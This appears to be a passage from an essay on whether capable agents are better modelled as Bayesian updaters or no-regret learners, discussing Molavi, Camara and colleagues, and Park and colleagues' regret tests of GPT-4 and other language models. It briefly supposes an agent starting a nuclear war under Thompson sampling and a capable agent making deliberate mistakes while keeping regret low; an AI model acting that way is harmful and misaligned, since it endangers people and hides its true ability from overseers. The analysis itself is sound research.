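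If she is right, a capable agent fits both descriptions. But her claim depends on what "natural" means. The commuter who never tries the bus has zero Bayesian regret under a prior that is certain the train is better, so without an independent account of which priors are natural, the claim rules out no behavior.

### What an observer could detect

An observer could try to tell which model fits a system by watching how its beliefs change. If a Bayesian's model of its evidence is correct, its posteriors must average to its prior, because it can't expect the evidence to move its beliefs in a known direction. An agent that starts at 50% on some claim and ends at 90% whatever evidence it sees seems to break this rule.

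It may still be following Bayes' rule exactly. Suppose it thinks a certain message arrives with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false, when in fact the message always arrives. Then it moves from 50% to 90% every time. Molavi (2025), in *Misspecified Bayesianism*, shows how far this kind of excuse extends. An agent's beliefs are consistent with Bayesian updating on some possibly misspecified model if, for some positive weight w,

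prior = w · (average posterior) + (1 − w) · (some other distribution)

In the example, w is one half, and the other distribution puts 10% on the claim and 90% against it, which is what the agent would have believed without the message.

With finitely many possibilities, each with positive prior probability, some w always works, so the condition rules out essentially nothing. It rules out more when the unknown quantity can be arbitrarily large, because the average posterior then can't have heavier tails than the prior. For example, if an agent's prior is a bell curve, the probability it assigns on average to extreme values can't fall off much more slowly than it would under a bell curve. Molavi concludes that testing for Bayesian updating may not be feasible in many environments.

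The excuse does become less plausible as the behavior gets stranger. An agent that always goes from 1% to 99% needs a w of about 0.01 or less, so it must expect the evidence it always receives only about one time in a hundred. An observer who also knew what the agent expected to see could detect the mismatch.

Language models make that kind of check possible because they generate text by assigning probabilities to what comes next. They can also learn a task from examples in their input without further training, an ability called in-context learning. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) study the question using the martingale property, which requires an agent's current forecast to equal the average of its next forecasts, weighted by its own probabilities.

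Laplace's rule has this property. After three heads in four flips, it gives heads a probability of 4/6, or 2/3. Another head would raise this to 5/7 and a tail would lower it to 4/7, and

2/3 · 5/7 + 1/3 · 4/7 = 2/3

The martingale test uses only the agent's own probabilities, not what actually happens, so a misspecified prior can't explain a failure. But a Bayesian can fail if it thinks the order of the data matters. The property holds for a Bayesian who thinks order is irrelevant, as with flips of a single coin. A Bayesian who has noticed an alternating pattern expects tails next and heads after that, and so fails the test without making a mistake. Any system that predicts one item at a time also defines a probability for every complete sequence, so we can always describe it as a Bayesian with a single hypothesis. The test can therefore reject a particular kind of Bayesian learning, but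 not Bayesianism in general.

A claim of low regret is just as hard to refute if nobody states the comparators. Every agent has zero regret against a class that contains only its own strategy, and no finite record can show that average regret won't eventually go to zero. However, an observer who fixes the comparators and knows the rewards can calculate regret so far with simple arithmetic, whereas finding a prior takes inference.

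The two models also differ on irreversible risks. Taylor gave the example of an agent that thinks there is a 5% chance that nuclear war would be good, say because it would eliminate other dangerous technology for a long time. Under Thompson sampling, the agent would start a war with probability 5% each time it drew a new hypothesis. If it learned nothing relevant between draws, the chance of war would pass one half after 14 draws. A Bayesian agent that maximized expected utility would not start a war, provided it thought the likely harm outweighed the possible benefit.

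Taylor thought humanity had handled such dangers by thinking about them, and gave the ban on ozone-destroying chemicals as another example. Kosoy replied that people acted on those chemicals only after some damage was apparent. She also wanted a theory of environments in which agents can learn enough about a trap before they reach it. In such environments, caution and low regret would be compatible. But a capable system that consistently refuses to run irreversible experiments whose outcome it can't predict looks more like a Bayesian weighing risks than a learner that explores everything.

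### Low regret as an assumption about people

Some economists already assume low regret in place of Bayesian rationality, for reasons close to premises 1 and 2. In *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent*, Camara, Hartline and Johnsen study how to design rules for a participant who is learning about an uncertain world. Economists usually assume that the designer and the participant share a prior. Camara, Hartline and Johnsen argue that without any assumption about how the world behaves, Bayesian rationality becomes "toothless" because it hardly restricts what the participant might do.

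The running example is a drug company that designs clinical trials to win a regulator's approval. If both believe that a third of drugs are good, the company's best trial recommends every good drug and half of the bad ones. A recommended drug is then equally likely to be good or bad, so the regulator may as well approve it, and the company gets two thirds of its drugs approved. A fully informative trial would get only a third approved. But the calculation depends on the shared prior, and in reality both sides have to learn about drug quality as the drugs arrive.

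Camara and colleagues replace the prior with a limit on the regulator's regret. This limit covers Bayesians with well-calibrated priors and many other kinds of learner. They cite Nekipelov and colleagues (2015), who used the same kind of assumption to work out how much bidders in repeated auctions value the goods.

A made-up auction shows how that can work. Over 1,000 rounds, a bidder always bids 2, wins 400 times and pays 450 in total. Bidding 3 would have won 500 times for a total of 700, and bidding 1 would have won 200 times for 150. If each win is worth v to the bidder, its regret is

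against always bidding 3: 100v − 250

against always bidding 1: 300 − 200v

Suppose the bidder's average regret is at most 0.05 per round, or 50 in total. Then v must lie between 1.25 and 3. This tells us something about the bidder's goals without guessing at its beliefs, which could also help someone studying an AI system whose goals are unknown. But we assumed low regret to get this range, so the range can't be evidence for low regret.

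Low ordinary regret is an awkward assumption when others react to an agent's choices. Camara and colleagues say it describes agents sophisticated enough to achieve low ordinary regret but unaware that they ought to care about policy regret. An agent that minimizes policy regret may have high ordinary regret, as the cooperator playing against tit-for-tat did. Camara and colleagues avoid the problem by having the designer commit to rules that ignore the agent's past responses, which makes the two kinds of regret equal.

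A second problem is that a capable agent can make mistakes on purpose and still have low regret. This matters more for premise 4, since it gets worse as agents become more capable. Camara and colleagues compare it to the tortoise and the hare. If both have an hour to cover a mile, the tortoise has to hurry, while the hare can rest or run in circles and still finish on time. In the drug example, suppose the regulator secretly knows the quality of every drug and a third of them are good. Always rejecting would be right two thirds of the time, so the regulator can deliberately get up to a third of its decisions wrong and still have low regret against the constant responses. It could use those mistakes to punish the company for trials it dislikes.

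Their solution is to raise the standard to match what the agent knows. Any useful information should eventually show up in how the agent behaves under different rules, so they measure its regret against strategies that use the information its behavior reveals. If this regret vanishes, then in games that meet some further conditions, the company can also achieve vanishing regret when it knows as much as the regulator. If the regulator may know more, the company has to accept an additional loss.

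A very capable AI might have low, or even negative, regret against simple comparators, and knowing this would help very little in predicting what it will do. A model based on low regret is informative only if the comparators are nearly as good as the agent, and an analyst who is less capable than the agent may not be able to name any such comparators.

### Language models in repeated decisions

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured the regret of several language models directly in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* They tested mainly GPT-4 and GPT-4o, along with GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mixtral-8x7b and Llama-3-70B, all of which are now far behind the best systems. In each round, the model received the loss for every action in all earlier rounds and gave a probability for each action. They prompted the model to use this history but didn't explain how or ask it to minimize regret.

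The main experiments used two actions with losses between 0 and 10. Some losses were random, while others drifted steadily or rose and fell in waves. Park and colleagues compared the language models with two algorithms that have regret guarantees, FTRL and FTPL. FTRL was in effect exponential weights, and FTPL was a version of Hannan's method of adding noise to past totals. In most cases the language models' regret appeared to grow more slowly than time, and GPT-4 sometimes did better than both algorithms.

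In the longest runs, of 500 rounds, GPT-4o received only the total loss of each action so far, which kept the prompts short. The researchers then estimated the exponent with which regret grew over time. An exponent below 1 suggests a no-regret learner.

| Losses | GPT-4o | FTRL | FTPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, uniform | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Random, bell curve | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Steady drift | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
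| Waves | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

A power of 0.85 is not very impressive, because halving the average regret then takes about a hundred times as many rounds, compared with about six times as many at a power of 0.6. The estimate for steady drift is also very uncertain.

Short runs can't really establish that regret is sublinear. Park and colleagues' second test checks whether average regret falls in more than half of the rounds. But a learner whose total regret after t rounds is t + 1 would pass both tests, even though its regret is linear. Its average regret is 1 + 1/t, which falls in every round but never gets below 1, and its estimated power over a finite run is slightly under 1.

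The positive results also fit both the Bayesian and the regret-based models. When losses vary randomly around a fixed average, a Bayesian agent that correctly assumes this would have low regret. The experiments with sequences designed to make low regret difficult are more informative.

In one of these, the better action alternated every round. An algorithm that always picks the action with the lowest total loss so far picks the worse action every round. GPT-4 found the pattern and had low regret. A learner that predicted the alternation perfectly would beat either constant action by about 5 per round, so its regret would be strongly negative. But a learner can have no regret relative to the two constant actions without finding the pattern. To describe what GPT-4 did, we have to add either a hypothesis about alternation or a comparator that alternates.

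Another sequence alternated for a while, and then one action was better for the rest of the 500 rounds. GPT-4 had negative regret, lower than both algorithms, when it saw the full history, but much higher regret than theirs when it saw only the totals. It was evidently using the order of the losses. Exponential weights ignores that order and uses only the totals, as does a Bayesian who assumes each action has a fixed average loss with normally distributed noise.

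GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo did badly on a noisier version of the alternating sequence. The worse action had a loss between 9 and 10, and the better action's loss gradually shrank toward zero. From the third round on, the better action still alternated perfectly. Across 20 runs, neither test could reject the hypothesis that the models' regret was linear. Choosing at random would have had almost no regret, so a learner has linear regret here only if it picks the worse action more often than chance. This fits neither a no-regret learner nor a Bayesian that gives reasonable weight to alternating patterns, which the same models could recognize when the numbers were cleaner.

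The last sequence was a version of Nachbar's contrary opponent. After the model stated its probabilities, the action with the higher probability was given a loss of 10 and the other a loss of 0. If the model put 70% on one action each round, it lost 7 per round on average, while the better constant action lost at most 5, so the model's regret was at least 2 per round. Regret stays sublinear only if the stated probabilities approach 50–50. The tests again failed to reject linear regret for either GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo.

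A no-regret learner must handle every sequence, so this failure is strong evidence against the claim that these models were no-regret learners in general. We would expect the same failure from a Bayesian whose hypotheses don't include an opponent who reacts, but it doesn't prove that the models were Bayesians, since many other learners would also fail this way. Park and colleagues say that they did not set out to decide whether language models are no-regret learners, because the evidence is mixed.

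They also had models play repeated games against one another without showing them the payoff tables. The models played six standard two-player games, each repeated 20 times, and 100 randomly generated games for three or four players. Regret again seemed to grow sublinearly in most cases, and it was often lower than the algorithms' regret. One of the six standard games was the prisoner's dilemma, where keeping ordinary regret low has the drawback of pushing players toward defection, as it did against tit-for-tat.

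### How training can produce either kind of agent

Park and colleagues also offer a hypothetical explanation for the low regret they observed. They suppose that the training text contains many decisions made by people. For each decision, the text includes a partial, noisy report of the true losses the person had in mind, along with the action that was best given those true losses. A model trained to predict the text learns how likely each action is, given the noisy report.

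This amounts to Thompson sampling. The probability that the model gives to an action is the posterior probability that the action is best. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ and the prior is nearly flat, then after t reports the posterior for each action's true loss is centered on its average so far, with a spread of σ/√t. Multiplying everything by t, the model in effect picks the action with the lowest value of

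total loss so far + σ · √t · (random noise)

That is Hannan's method, with about the right amount of noise to keep regret low on any sequence of bounded losses. For example, with σ = 1 and totals of 48 and 55 after 100 rounds, it picks the better action about 69% of the time.

So a learner can arrive at no-regret behavior through a Bayesian calculation, even though the calculation assumes that the true losses never change and the guarantee covers sequences where they do. In this case, the two models describe the same behavior, so it makes little sense to ask which is correct. But the explanation can't fully account for GPT-4's behavior, because Hannan's method would have coped with the contrary opponent. Park and colleagues stress that the explanation is hypothetical, in part because the companies have not published the details of how they trained these models.

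Meta-training, which means training a system on many different tasks, gives a more general reason to expect Bayesian behavior. If training rewards average performance over tasks drawn from some distribution, the best possible system is by definition the Bayes-optimal one with that distribution as its prior. Suppose we train a network to predict flips of coins whose biases we draw uniformly between 0 and 1, and we score it by log loss. No predictor can do better on average than Laplace's rule, so a network that learned the task perfectly would reproduce the rule, even if its code contained no explicit prior.

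This is also a small-scale example of Taylor's point about evolution. Selection on a range of tasks gives the system a prior that suits those tasks but not necessarily others, and outside them the system may not even behave like a Bayesian. A particular alternating sequence of 20 flips has a probability of only about one in four million under the training distribution, so it would probably never appear in a million training sequences. Laplace's rule gives a forecast of one half after that sequence. The network might do the same or something quite different, and its training score would be practically unaffected either way. The Bayesian description is most reliable on the kinds of data that are common in training, where the prior is also close to correct, but Premise 1 is about the other cases.

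Developers can train for low regret instead. Park and colleagues designed a training objective that penalizes regret directly, without needing examples of the best action. They proved that minimizing this objective can lead to FTRL in a very small network with a single layer of the attention mechanism that language models use. The networks they trained this way had sublinear regret on both the noisy alternating sequence and the contrary opponent, where GPT-4 had failed.

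Which model fits a system may therefore depend more on what its developers trained it to do than on how capable it is. The networks that handled the contrary opponent were far less capable than GPT-4 at almost everything else. This is a problem for premise 4, which treats low regret as a mark of capable agents in general. The experiments are also very different from the settings that motivated the premise. They involve only a few actions and no permanent mistakes, and the environment doesn't react except in the games and with the contrary opponent.
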